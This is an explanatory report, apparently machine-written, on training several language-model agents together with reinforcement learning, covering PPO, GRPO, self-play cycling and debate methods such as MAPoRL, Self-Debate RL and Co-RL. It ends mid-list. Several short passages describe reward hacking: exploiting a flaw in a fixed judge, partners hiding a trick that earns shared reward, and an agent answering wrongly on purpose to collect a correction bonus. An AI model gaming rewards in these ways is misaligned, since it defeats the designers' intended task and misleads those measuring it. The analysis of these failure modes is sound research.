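# Training language-model agents together with reinforcement learning: policy-gradient updates, credit assignment and self-play

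## How reinforcement learning trains one language model, and what changes with several

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result, and making the actions behind good results more likely. Developers first used it widely on language models to fit chatbots to human preferences, and later to improve the models' mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. In most of this training, one model writes a response and receives a single score for it.

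Multi-agent training replaces the single response with a conversation. Two or more models, or one model in several roles, exchange messages, and the reward depends on the outcome. They may be partners working on a problem, or opponents in a game or a debate. Each participant is called an agent, and its prompt sets its role, the part it plays in the conversation, so a single set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can play several roles. Researchers call it co-training when one training run updates two or more agents or roles on conversations they produce together, and self-play when a model's partner or opponent is itself or a recent copy of itself. Nearly all the arithmetic is the same as for one model.

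### The policy gradient

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next token based on the text so far, then samples one. In reinforcement learning, the text so far is the state s, the next token is the action a, and the rule that assigns the probabilities is the policy π(a | s). A complete sampled response or conversation is a rollout. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes the standard set-up for reasoning problems, in which the reward R comes only at the end, for example 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Such a reward is called verifiable because a program can compute it from a known solution, a test or the rules of a game.

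Training should raise the average reward J. The trouble is that a verdict of right or wrong has no slope to climb: a tiny change in the weights does not make a given wrong answer slightly less wrong. It does make that answer slightly less probable, and the policy gradient exploits this. Write π(y) for the probability of a whole response y. Then J is the sum of π(y)·R(y) over all responses, and its gradient (∇, the direction in which to move the weights) is

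∇J = sum of R(y)·∇π(y) = average of R(y)·∇log π(y).

The second step uses the identity ∇π = π·∇log π to turn a sum over every possible text, which would be infeasible to compute, into an average over texts that the model samples. The logarithm also splits a response y into its tokens, since log π(y) is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the same result for a model that acts in an environment. The terms describing the environment drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on the model's weights. With several agents, the terms for the other agents' messages drop out for the same reason.

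The raw gradient estimate is noisy. Suppose a model solves a problem three times in four. With raw rewards, every correct answer in the sample gets the same full push upward and every wrong answer gets none, so the update depends heavily on which correct answers were sampled. To reduce this noise, one usually subtracts a baseline b, the reward expected before the outcome is known. Here the baseline is 0.75, so a correct answer counts +0.25 and a wrong one −0.75. Reward minus baseline is called the advantage, and it determines how strongly the update encourages or discourages a response. Subtracting the baseline does not change the average gradient, because the average of b·∇log π(y) equals b times the gradient of the sum of all response probabilities, which is zero since that sum is always 1. This argument requires that the baseline not depend on the response it is subtracted from.

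### PPO: several steps from one batch

Sampling is slow, so developers like to take more than one gradient step on each batch of rollouts; one to four is common practice, according to Lambert. After the first step, though, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the batch. The correction is to weight each token by the probability ratio ρ, its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Left to itself, this invites very large updates. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced the method known as PPO, which maximises for each token

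min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ),

where A is the advantage and "clip" pulls any ratio outside the range back to its nearest edge. They suggested ε = 0.2, which gives a range from 0.8 to 1.2.

Take a token with advantage +1 whose probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.3. Its ratio is 1.5. The unclipped term is 1.5, the clipped term is 1.2, and the smaller of the two is 1.2. If the probability rose further the value would still be 1.2. The slope is zero, and this token adds nothing to the next step. The minimum earns its place in the other cases:

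| Ratio ρ | Advantage A | Unclipped | Clipped | Objective | Effect on the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | none: the good token has already gained enough |
| 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | pushes the token back down |
| 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | pushes the token back up |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | none: the bad token has already lost enough |

So the objective goes flat only where the policy has already moved far in the desired direction, and the gradient still corrects moves in the wrong direction. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that clipping limits the incentive to move but doesn't bound the ratio itself. Because tokens share the same weights, updates on other tokens can push a clipped token's ratio even further. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics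 tasks, using a scale where an untrained policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average score was 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping or other restraint. Those policies were tiny networks, but taking several unrestrained steps on old data is dangerous in general.

PPO usually takes its baseline from a value network, a second network that learns to predict the future reward at each point in the text. This gives every token its own advantage. Reinforcement-learning papers call this network a critic, but this report uses "value network" because in work on debate, a critic is an agent whose role is to find fault with another agent's answer.

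Training runs often penalize the policy for drifting from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Its main purpose is to keep the policy from producing odd text that a learned reward overrates. Lambert notes that many training runs on checkable problems now omit the penalty.

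### GRPO: the group as baseline

A value network is typically about as large as the policy, and when the reward comes only with the last token, accurate predictions for all the earlier tokens are hard to learn. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a mathematics model with seven billion parameters, dropped the value network and introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model answers the same prompt several times (64 times in that work), and each answer's advantage is

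A = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token of an answer receives that answer's advantage, and the rest of the objective is the same as PPO's clipped objective. *DeepSeekMath* updated the model only once per batch, and the ratio is always 1 on the first update, so clipping had no effect there.

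If all four answers had been right, or all four wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the group would contribute nothing to the update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated from published solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems that this would happen in 44% of groups of eight. They also proved that for right-or-wrong rewards, the update on a prompt equals the standard deviation of the rewards times a contrast, which is the average direction that favours the right answers minus the average direction that favours the wrong ones. For a given contrast, an evenly split group therefore gets the largest update.

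*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, warns that dividing by the standard deviation inflates the advantages on prompts the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. The warning holds for the odd answer out. In a group with seven right answers and one wrong, the wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and each right one gets +0.38. The effect on the prompt as a whole is milder. By Bay and Yearick's identity, a seven-to-one group carries about 66% of the weight of an evenly split one with the division and about 44% without it, so the division gives lopsided prompts more weight, but still less than evenly split ones. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division. It also changes how the loss averages over tokens, because the original formula penalizes each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one.

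### Adding agents

With several agents the natural unit grows. The state is the transcript so far, and an action is a whole message, also called a turn. Inside the turn the model still writes token by token, and the formulas above still apply to each token. Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, write each agent as a policy conditioned on the prompt and on everything earlier agents wrote, which fits a common pipeline of planner, solver and checker. The probability of the whole conversation is then the product of the probabilities of its messages. Its logarithm is a sum over turns, and each agent's gradient keeps only that agent's own turns:

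gradient for agent i = average over rollouts of the sum, over i's messages, of (i's advantage)·∇log π(message | transcript).

In code, a mask keeps the partner's words from contributing any gradient to the agent's update, but the words stay in the context and influence what the agent writes.

The agents' rewards define the game. Rewards may be shared, as when a solver and a reviewer both receive 1 if the final answer is right. In a zero-sum game, such as a debate with one winner, one agent's gain is exactly the other's loss. In a mixed game, the agents' interests partly overlap. For example, two negotiators both get a higher reward if they reach a deal, but each gets more when the terms favor it. The update rule is the same in all these games, and only the advantage differs. Even when both agents in a zero-sum game share one set of weights, their updates do not simply cancel, because each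 agent's reward multiplies the gradient of the log-probability of that agent's own messages.

Splitting a task among agents does not always make it easier to learn. Su and Wu compared how many samples a single agent and a team need for the same task. If the subtasks are independent, the hardest one determines how many samples the team needs. If later subtasks depend on earlier ones, the difficulties accumulate and the team's advantage shrinks. Agents in a conversation read each other's messages, so the subtasks in most conversations are dependent. The analysis also assumes that all agents maximise one average reward, so it applies to partners and has little bearing on opponents.

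Designers must also decide whether the agents share weights. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, shared them wherever the agents had the same kinds of observations and actions, and found that this made learning more efficient. Language-model agents nearly always meet this condition, since they all read and write text and the prompt tells each its role. Sharing needs only one model in memory, and what one role learns is available to the others. But the roles also interfere with each other, because an update on the reviewer's messages changes the solver too. Separate weights let the roles specialise but require a second model.

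In a simultaneous update, both agents compute their steps against each other's old policies and apply them together. In an alternating update, one agent updates first, and the second computes its step against the first one's new policy. When both roles share one set of weights that learns from their messages in the same batch, the update is necessarily simultaneous.

### Why the surroundings keep changing

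For each agent, its partner is part of the environment. A reviewer that writes "check the third line" gets a reward only if the solver acts on such remarks. If the solver learns to ignore them, the same message in the same transcript no longer gets a reward, even though the reviewer and the problem haven't changed. This kind of change in the environment is called non-stationarity. It makes old rollouts outdated, because they record how the partner used to reply, and a value network trained on them predicts the wrong reward.

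Noise also grows, because each agent's reward now depends on what the other agents happened to do. In *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) analysed a toy game in which agents choose between two actions, at first by a coin toss, and earn a reward only when their choices all match. A gradient estimated from a single sample is zero unless the agents earn the reward, so each added agent halves the chance of a step in the right direction. OpenAI described a related failure in early experiments where a speaker had to tell a listener where to go. When the speaker's messages were inconsistent, the listener often learned to ignore them. The speaker then got no feedback about whether it had said the right thing, and training rarely recovered.

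Lowe and colleagues proposed a remedy that became known as multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG). Each agent acts only on what it can observe, but during training its value network also receives the observations and actions of all the other agents. Given all the agents' actions, what happens next doesn't depend on the policies that chose them, so the value network's learning problem stays fixed even while the agents change. Developers discard the value networks after training. Because each agent has its own value network, the agents' payoffs can be shared, opposed or mixed.

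Yu and colleagues added a similar value network to PPO and called the result multi-agent PPO (MAPPO). They compared it with independent PPO, whose value network receives only the agent's own observations. The two performed about equally well on most StarCraft combat maps. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards, independent PPO scored about the same as MAPPO with two players (24.00 points against 23.89) but fell behind as players were added, scoring 20.75 against 23.04 with five. The extra information available to MAPPO's value network therefore mattered most where many players held different information. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, places both methods in the family named in the title and describes it as the most common in multi-agent reinforcement learning. Once trained, agents in this family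 act only on their own observations, but their training can use anything, including a value network with access to all information.

Language-model agents have less need of this device. When they all read one public transcript, a value network that reads the same transcript already sees every message. GRPO has no value network that could become outdated, and it computes its baseline from fresh rollouts with the current partners. However, it compares several answers to the same prompt, and these are hard to collect for a second speaker, who replies to a different first message in each rollout. In both cases, the partner still changes after the update.

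### Matching pennies

A very small game shows what this can do to training. In matching pennies each of two players picks heads or tails. Player 1 wins a penny if the choices match, and player 2 wins it if they differ. The only equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone, is for both to play heads half the time. Sanders, Galla and Shapiro (2011), in *Effects of noise on convergent game learning dynamics*, write the probabilities of heads as ½ + x and ½ + y, so that x and y measure the players' distances from even play. The choices match with probability

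(½ + x)(½ + y) + (½ − x)(½ − y) = ½ + 2xy,

which gives player 1 an expected payoff of 4xy and player 2 an expected payoff of −4xy.

Let both players take a gradient step of size h at the same time. Player 1's payoff rises with x at the rate 4y, and player 2's rises with y at the rate −4x, so

new x = x + 4hy, new y = y − 4hx.

Square both and add. The cross terms, +8hxy and −8hxy, cancel, and what remains is

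(new x)² + (new y)² = (1 + 16h²)(x² + y²).

Each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by more than 1 for any step size h, though a smaller h slows the growth. Player 1 tries to match, player 2 tries to avoid a match, and each responds to the other's previous probability. With h = 0.05, the factor is 1.04. Two players who start at x = 0.1 and y = 0 circle the equilibrium about two and a half times and are more than 0.5 away from it after 83 steps, and 0.5 is the furthest either probability can move from equilibrium. The players then reach the boundary, where a player picks one side every time.

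If the players instead take turns, with player 2 computing its step from the new x, the quantity x² + y² + 4hxy stays constant from round to round, which for small h keeps play on an oval. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved that for the plain payoff xy, simultaneous steps diverge, while alternating steps stay bounded but never settle. The average of the alternating strategies does approach equilibrium. For zero-sum games whose equilibrium uses every available action, Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, proved that the error of this average shrinks like 1/T after T rounds, compared with the standard guarantee of 1/√T for simultaneous play. After 10,000 rounds, these rates give errors of a ten-thousandth and a hundredth,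 up to constants. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (2026) gives a stronger result for one method from a different family. Its alternating version converges, while its simultaneous version stays away from equilibrium permanently in a game built from rock-paper-scissors.

Guarantees about averages are of limited use for training a language model, because developers normally deploy the last version and not a mixture of all the versions from training. Averages can also hide the cycling. *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in Iterated General-Sum Games* (2013) proves that in games with two actions per player, the average payoffs under gradient ascent approach those of an equilibrium even when the strategies never converge. A win rate that stays near one half can therefore mean either that two opponents have converged or that their strategies are still cycling.

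Pulling each player towards an "anchor" strategy helps more directly. Sanders and colleagues use an average of the player's own past strategies as the anchor, and with suitable settings play converges to equilibrium. If the anchor never moves, the pull resembles the penalty for drift from a reference model. In the example above, with h = 0.05, moving each player slightly more than 2% of the way back to a fixed anchor at each step is enough to turn the outward spiral inward. Play then settles between the anchor and the equilibrium, which biases the result towards the starting model. It is uncertain how far these results carry over to networks with billions of weights and noisy gradients, but there too each side adjusts to an opponent that has already moved, which is what causes the cycling.

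### Credit assignment and reward hacking

Credit assignment means deciding how much of a final result each agent, turn or token is responsible for. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, which is crude but works tolerably well for short solutions. Zhang reports that agents working with tools often take 10 to 100 turns and write 100,000 tokens or more. Over that many turns, one bad decision at the third turn receives the same penalty as dozens of sound ones after it. In a conversation between agents, credit must also be divided among them. Suppose a solver has the right answer, a reviewer wrongly objects, and the solver ignores the objection. If both share a reward of 1, the update encourages the bad objection along with the good answer.

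A more careful method would replace a message with a different one, continue the conversation from that point, and compare the rewards. This measures what the message contributed, given how the other agents then behave. It requires extra rollouts for every message examined, and the result changes as the other agents learn. There is little research on the multi-agent version. Of the 56 core methods Zhang collected from work up to the end of July 2026, four were for several agents.

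Even perfect credit assignment only distributes the reward that the designers wrote down, which is often a stand-in for what they want. Reward hacking is raising the measured reward without doing better at the intended task. Learned rewards are the most vulnerable, because a model that scores text misjudges some of it, and training pushes the policy towards whatever scores well. Verifiable rewards leave less room for hacking, but a program that checks only the final answer still gives full reward to a lucky guess. In multi-agent training, the reward often comes from a judge, a model that reads the conversation, decides the outcome and stays fixed during training. Exploiting a flaw in the judge is called judge hacking. Some designs instead use a verifier, a model trained to estimate whether an answer is correct, and may keep training it alongside the agents. When partners share a reward, both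 lose if one exposes the trick that earns it, but an opponent can gain by exposing it if the judge can follow the explanation.

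## Models that discuss a question and are rewarded for improving each other's answers

In multi-agent debate, several language models answer the same question, read one another's answers and then revise their own, although no agent has a side to defend and no judge picks a winner. Extra rounds of discussion often fail to raise accuracy when the models haven't been trained for it. In *MAPoRL*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the models having been trained to answer questions but never rewarded for discussing them well. Their method, also called MAPoRL, applies reinforcement learning to the discussions, with rewards that largely coincide across agents.

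### The protocol and the reward

Each agent first answers alone. At every later turn, it receives the question and all the answers so far, including its own, and writes a new answer. After the last turn, the majority answer counts as the group's answer.

A verifier supplies the reward. Park and colleagues trained it beforehand to read a solution and estimate, at each token, the probability that the final answer will be correct. It classified 91 to 92% of answers correctly. If each agent earned only the score of its own answer, it would have no reason to write anything useful to the others, so the reward also counts what happens later. For agent a's answer at turn t, out of T turns, the "influence-aware" reward is

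R = [ V(own answer at t) + Σ γ^(t′−t) · (average V of all agents' answers at t′) ] / Σ γ^(t′−t),

where V is the verifier's score and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later turns. The sum in the numerator runs over the turns after t. The sum in the denominator also includes t itself, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1. At the last turn only the agent's own score remains.

Suppose three agents score 0.99, 0.11 and 0.65 at the second of three turns, then 0.85, 0.98 and 0.99 at the third. The third-turn average is 0.94. With γ = 1, the first agent's second-turn answer receives a reward of (0.99 + 0.94)/2 = 0.965, and the second agent's receives (0.11 + 0.94)/2 = 0.525. The second agent's answer was almost certainly wrong, but it still receives more than half the maximum reward because the group scored well on the next turn.

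Within one discussion, every agent receives the same credit for the later turns, whoever caused the improvement, so the reward's name slightly overstates what the formula measures. Influence shows up only across many discussions, which makes this a noisy way to learn who helped. If a certain kind of message tends to precede better answers than the value network predicted, its average advantage is positive. A later method, *MADA-RL* (2026), addresses the problem more directly by using a counterfactual advantage to train the agents that assess earlier answers. This advantage compares an outcome with what would have happened otherwise.

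Training uses multi-agent PPO, with the usual clipped objective and a penalty for drift from a reference model. In the formal set-up, each agent has separate weights for each turn. Each message receives its reward R at its last token, and the value network takes the whole discussion so far as input. Standard generalized advantage estimation then computes the advantage from the network's predictions at successive tokens.

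### Paying agents to change minds

Park and colleagues also added four adjustable incentives to this reward. Two of them concern an agent's own revisions, with a bonus for changing a wrong answer to a right one and a penalty for the reverse. One weight applies when most of the previous answers were wrong and the agent has to find something useful in them. A separate weight applies when most were right and the agent only has to recognise a good argument.

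The other two incentives reward an agent for its effect on the other agents. An agent with a right answer can earn a bonus for persuading the others to adopt it. An agent with a wrong answer can also earn a bonus if the others then reach the right one, since a failed attempt may contain a useful step.

An agent could collect a correction bonus by starting with a wrong answer on purpose. The verifier's score for the first answer discourages this, but only while the bonus is small compared with the score the agent gives up.

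### The collaboration game

Park and colleagues use a small game to argue for training agents together rather than training one against a fixed partner. At each turn an agent either collaborates, by contributing an unfinished idea, or works alone. Working alone is more likely to produce a correct answer immediately, but the benefit of collaborating comes later, when the pooled ideas solve the problem.

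Take two turns and let the reward be 0.6 for working alone, 0.4 for collaborating and 1 once the agents have pooled their ideas. If both collaborate at the first turn, each receives 1 at the second. Otherwise each works alone at the second turn and receives 0.6. An agent's total is then:

| First move | Partner collaborates | Partner works alone |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborate | 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 |
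| Work alone | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |

If the partner collaborates with probability π, collaborating earns 1.0 + 0.4π on average, while working alone always earns 1.2. Collaborating does at least as well as working alone only if π is at least one half. An agent trained against a fixed partner that rarely collaborates will learn to work alone, because that is the best response to such a partner. In simulated games of 10 and 20 turns, an agent that responded optimally to a fixed partner tended to avoid collaboration even when the partner collaborated 50 to 70% of the time. Two agents at a joint equilibrium collaborated much more.

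Co-training does not guarantee collaboration. In the two-turn game, each learner moves towards collaborating when its partner's probability of collaborating is above one half, and away from it when that probability is below one half. Two learners who both start at 0.4 will therefore both learn to work alone. Park and colleagues state a condition under which co-trained agents should end up collaborating, but the printed version swaps two of the rewards. Their payoffs imply that the reward for pooled ideas must exceed three times the reward for working alone minus twice the reward for collaborating. In this example that threshold is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1, which equals the reward for pooled ideas, so the theory predicts neither result. This is the argument for the extra incentives, which raise the reward for successful collaboration.

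The game's result also depends on whether one or both agents must collaborate to meet the threshold. In the game's general description, one collaborative move by either agent is enough in the two-turn case, but the payoffs behind the published result require both to collaborate. If one were enough, a collaborator would earn 1.4 whatever the partner did, while an agent working alone would earn 1.2 + 0.4π by profiting from the partner's effort. Collaborating would then be at least as good as working alone only if the partner collaborated at most half the time, which reverses the published result.

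The game's fixed partner also differs from a frozen language model. The fixed partner collaborates at a set rate, whatever the other agent does. A frozen model's weights don't change, but it still reads each message and may respond well to a good one, so another model could plausibly learn to discuss with it. Park and colleagues did not run the direct test, which would compare a model trained with a frozen partner to a co-trained pair. The game gives a reason why co-training might be necessary, but it is weak evidence that language models need it.

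### What MAPoRL achieved

The experiments used GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, and ANLI, in which the model decides whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. Park and colleagues trained agents in pairs and tested them in groups of three. The trained agents became more accurate as the discussion went on, whereas the untrained ones did not reliably improve with extra turns.

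Some of the skill carried over to the other dataset. After training on ANLI alone, agents reached 0.720 accuracy at the third turn on GSM8K, compared with 0.640 for untrained agents. Training left accuracy without discussion unchanged, which suggests that the models had not simply become better at answering the questions. Supervised fine-tuning, in which models imitate recorded discussions, did not produce the same improvement. Changing the weights of the four incentives did not consistently produce more of the revisions they were meant to encourage.

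The agents could see the verifier's scores during the discussion, so they may have learned to adopt the highest-scored answer rather than to discuss. Doing so would raise accuracy from turn to turn, leave solo accuracy unchanged and transfer to any dataset on which the scores were informative. It would also require very little understanding of the other agents' reasoning. Hiding the scores would help distinguish between the two explanations.

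The verifier was also vulnerable to reward hacking, as other learned rewards are. Park and colleagues encountered this and had to patch the reward. The models were small by current standards, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and quantised, meaning their weights were stored at reduced precision to save memory. They wrote short answers to fairly easy questions. It is hard to know from these results how the method would behave on problems that take pages of reasoning.

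In *CoMAS*, Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) partially checked MAPoRL by re-running it as a baseline for their own method. They replaced the learned verifier with rules that check the answer, used a simpler policy-gradient method instead of PPO, and trained a three-billion-parameter model on 2,000 problems in mathematics, programming and science. Accuracy in discussion rose on six of seven benchmarks but fell by 1.4 points on the seventh, the harder mathematics set MATH-500, for an average gain of 1.4 points. In a different conversation format, AutoGen, the same training lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 2.6 points and raised it by 5.4 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

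No benchmark in that comparison had more than 500 questions, so a change of a point or two on any one of them could be chance. More importantly, the model also gained about one point on average when it answered alone, so most of the small improvement in discussion may come from the model simply getting better at solving problems. The original experiments seemed to rule out that explanation.

### Self-Debate RL: one model and its own disagreements

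Later work replaced the learned verifier with verifiable rewards. *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* (2026) still trains several policies, using an extension of GRPO, and gives each agent a verifiable reward in each round. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) simplified the setup further by training a single model on disagreements among its own answers.

Self-Debate RL samples eight answers to a problem and gives each +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. It then picks two, either at random or by taking one with the most common final answer and one with the second most common. It presents one to the model as the model's own earlier answer and the other as another agent's. The model must compare them, criticise the conflicting steps and answer again. It does this four or eight times for the same pair, and each new answer is scored the same way. The update uses both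 the original and the new answers.

Fixing the pair of first answers lets GRPO collect a group of replies to the same prompt, which is otherwise hard to do for a second speaker. It also means that a first answer earns nothing for helping the revision that follows, so the reward has no influence term or bonus for persuasion. The model learns to solve problems and judge conflicting solutions, and may learn to write first answers that are useful to others only as a by-product.

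Liu and colleagues tested groups of five copies of the trained model on four mathematics benchmarks. The comparison models had ordinary training with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO. The results below, in per cent, are for training pairs chosen by frequency:

| Model | Training | Majority vote before discussion | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | DAPO | 32.8 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Self-Debate RL | 34.1 | 35.8 |
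| Qwen3-4B | DAPO | 52.8 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | Self-Debate RL | 54.2 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | DAPO | 54.2 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-Debate RL | 56.7 | 61.6 |

Accuracy after discussion should be compared with the vote before it, because a vote over five independent answers is already more accurate than a single answer. A round of discussion added almost nothing to the vote after ordinary training, but added 1.7 to 4.9 points after Self-Debate RL. The extra training steps do not explain this gain, since a four-billion-parameter model with only 125 steps of Self-Debate RL reached 55.8% after discussion, compared with 52.9% for the DAPO model after 200 steps.

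For the four-billion-parameter model, the rate of changes from wrong to right answers rose from 5.3% to 9.4%, averaged over the benchmarks, while the rate of changes from right to wrong fell from 3.3% to 2.2%. The model was not shown verifier scores, so this is better evidence of a learned skill than MAPoRL's rising accuracy. The results outside mathematics are less impressive. On four tests covering common sense, medicine and human preferences, Self-Debate RL gave higher accuracy after discussion than DAPO (73.8% against 70.7%), but discussion contributed only 0.2 points of the Self-Debate RL group's score.

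More rounds do not keep helping, and Liu and colleagues offer a model of why. Picture an agent's belief as a pile of votes for the possible answers, where p is the share for the correct one. Reading its peers adds their votes to the pile. If they are right as often as the agent is, its expected share stays the same. Only the agent's own criticism can shift it. Let δ be the extra weight that this criticism gives the correct answer, compared with what p alone would predict. Then

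expected new p = p + δ / (S + C),

where S is the size of the pile and C is what each round adds. With S = 5, C = 5 and δ = 1, the first three rounds add 0.10, 0.067 and 0.05. The gains shrink because each round's criticism joins a larger pile.

The agents grow more alike because they have read the same texts. N agents whose answers have correlation ρ are equivalent to about N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent voters, so five agents with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7.

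Discussion can also lower accuracy. On MATH-500, one round reduced the four-billion-parameter DAPO model's accuracy from 86.9% to 83.1%. The drop was smaller with Self-Debate RL, from 87.0% to 85.9%. Wrong answers on this benchmark were longer than right ones, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the long, mistaken solutions dominated what the agents read and led others to the same error.

### Co-RL: mutual rewards without a conversation

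*Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) trains two models with no known answers and no discussion, so neither model reads the other's work. The models have separate weights, and each answers a problem 12 times. Each model's most common answer becomes the target for the other. A response earns a reward of 1 if it matches the target and 0 otherwise, and GRPO then updates each model separately.

An earlier method, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority answer, which reinforces whatever the model already tends to answer, right or wrong. A second model can prevent this if it makes different mistakes. Yang and colleagues analysed a simplified case with one right answer and all wrong answers treated as one. Under TTRL, a model whose probability of answering correctly starts above one half converges on the right answer, and one that starts below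 converges on a wrong one. Two models that train together and learn at the same rate both become right if their starting probabilities add up to more than 1, and both become wrong if they add up to less.

So models that start at 0.9 and 0.2 both end up right, although the second would have failed alone. But models that start at 0.6 and 0.3 both end up wrong, although the first would have succeeded alone. The dynamics resemble those of the collaboration game, where each learner also moves up if its partner is above one half and down if its partner is below. If every pair of starting points were equally likely, Co-RL would raise the share of cases in which both models end up right from a quarter to a half. It would raise the share in which both end up wrong by the same amount, so average accuracy would not change. The method helps only if the models are, on the whole, more confident when they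 are right than when they are wrong.

Co-RL seems to have improved both partners in the models tested. Yang and colleagues paired Qwen2.5-7B with Llama-3.1-8B and gave one of them rephrased versions of the questions. Over seven benchmarks, Qwen's average rose from 50.4% to 58.3% and Llama's from 44.7% to 47.7%. TTRL reached 54.9% and 46.1%. Training on the known answers reached 57.9% and 47.1%, but these scores are too close to Co-RL's to establish that Co-RL is better. In another run, Qwen2.5-7B improved to 57.4% with a three-billion-parameter partner, which also improved.

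Training two models takes twice as much compute as training one, so Yang and colleagues also trained both members of each pair separately with TTRL and let them vote together. The Co-RL pairs still scored 2.0 to 3.1 points higher. Across twelve runs, pairs that disagreed more at the end of training had gained more over TTRL. Before training, exactly one of two models from different developers was right on 29 to 31% of problems, compared with 19 to 25% for two samples from the same model.

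Yang and colleagues also report a higher average than MAPoRL, 63.0% against 58.2%. The MAPoRL figure comes from the re-run by Xue and colleagues, in a test where one model answers several times and the majority answer is used. The test involves no discussion, so the comparison doesn't show which method trains models to be better discussion partners.

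## Comparing each role's answers only with its own

In the methods above, every agent has the same job, answering the question. Many teams of language models divide the work instead. For example, one model writes a program and another writes tests for it. GRPO is hard to apply to such teams because it compares each answer with the average of a group, and a program and a test are not attempts at the same task. In *STRONGER-MAS*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed a version called AT-GRPO (agent- and turn-wise GRPO), which compares a message only with others that the same role wrote in reply to the same prompt.

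### What goes wrong with one average

Suppose a coder and a tester work on one problem in four rollouts. From the second turn on, the coder's prompt includes the program and test results from its own rollout, so the prompts differ and each coder message forms a group of one. Its reward equals the group's mean, so its advantage is zero. Software that uses the raw reward in such cases produces an update, but without the noise reduction that a baseline is meant to provide.

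Putting both roles' answers into one group is simpler, but it compares the tester's answers with a mean and standard deviation that aren't its own. If four programs earn rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0, and four sets of tests earn 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, the pooled mean is 0.325 and the pooled standard deviation is 0.396. The tester's own mean is 0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Message | Reward | Advantage, pooled | Advantage within the role |
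|---|---|---|---|
| Better program | 1 | +1.70 | +1 |
| Worse program | 0 | −0.82 | −1 |
| Better tests | 0.2 | −0.32 | +1 |
| Worse tests | 0.1 | −0.57 | −1 |

With pooling, the update discourages even the tester's best work. The harm is less direct than it looks, though. A baseline that is off by a constant leaves the average gradient unchanged, so over many samples the tester would still move towards better tests. What suffers is each single update, which becomes noisier. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, proved that pooling multiplies the average squared size of an agent's gradient by roughly

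[ (agent's standard deviation)² + (agent's mean − pooled mean)² ] / (pooled standard deviation)²,

compared with using the agent's own mean and standard deviation. The coder's multiplier in this example is 1.79 and the tester's is 0.21. About 92% of the tester's figure comes from the gap between the means, which carries no information about which tests are better. Meanwhile the pooled standard deviation shrinks the difference in advantage between good and bad tests from 2 to 0.25.

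Feng and colleagues' remedy, Dr. MAS, keeps ordinary rollouts and normalises each agent's rewards with that agent's own statistics. They tested it on a team of three that answers questions with a search engine: one agent decides whether the team needs more evidence, one writes the search queries and one writes the answer. All three receive the same final reward, but their average rewards differ because an agent called mostly in difficult rollouts takes part in more failures. SPIRAL, a self-play method for games, also keeps a separate running baseline for each role.

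With pooled statistics and a separate seven-billion-parameter model for each agent, average accuracy was 28.0%. Giving each agent its own mean raised it to 39.1%, its own standard deviation to 42.9%, and both to 43.8%. Separating the standard deviations therefore helped more than separating the means. In the pooled run, the search agent's gradients grew until they were numerically undefined, and the team stopped calling that agent. The headline gain for Dr. MAS on search tasks, 15.2%, is relative, and most of it comes from the setting where this collapse occurred. In the other three search settings, Dr. MAS added between 1.1 and 2.4 percentage points.

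### AT-GRPO step by step

Zhao and colleagues solve the same problem by creating groups whose prompts really are identical. Training on one problem goes as follows:

1. The first agent writes several candidate messages in reply to the same prompt. Zhao and colleagues used four.
2. A program scores each candidate immediately.
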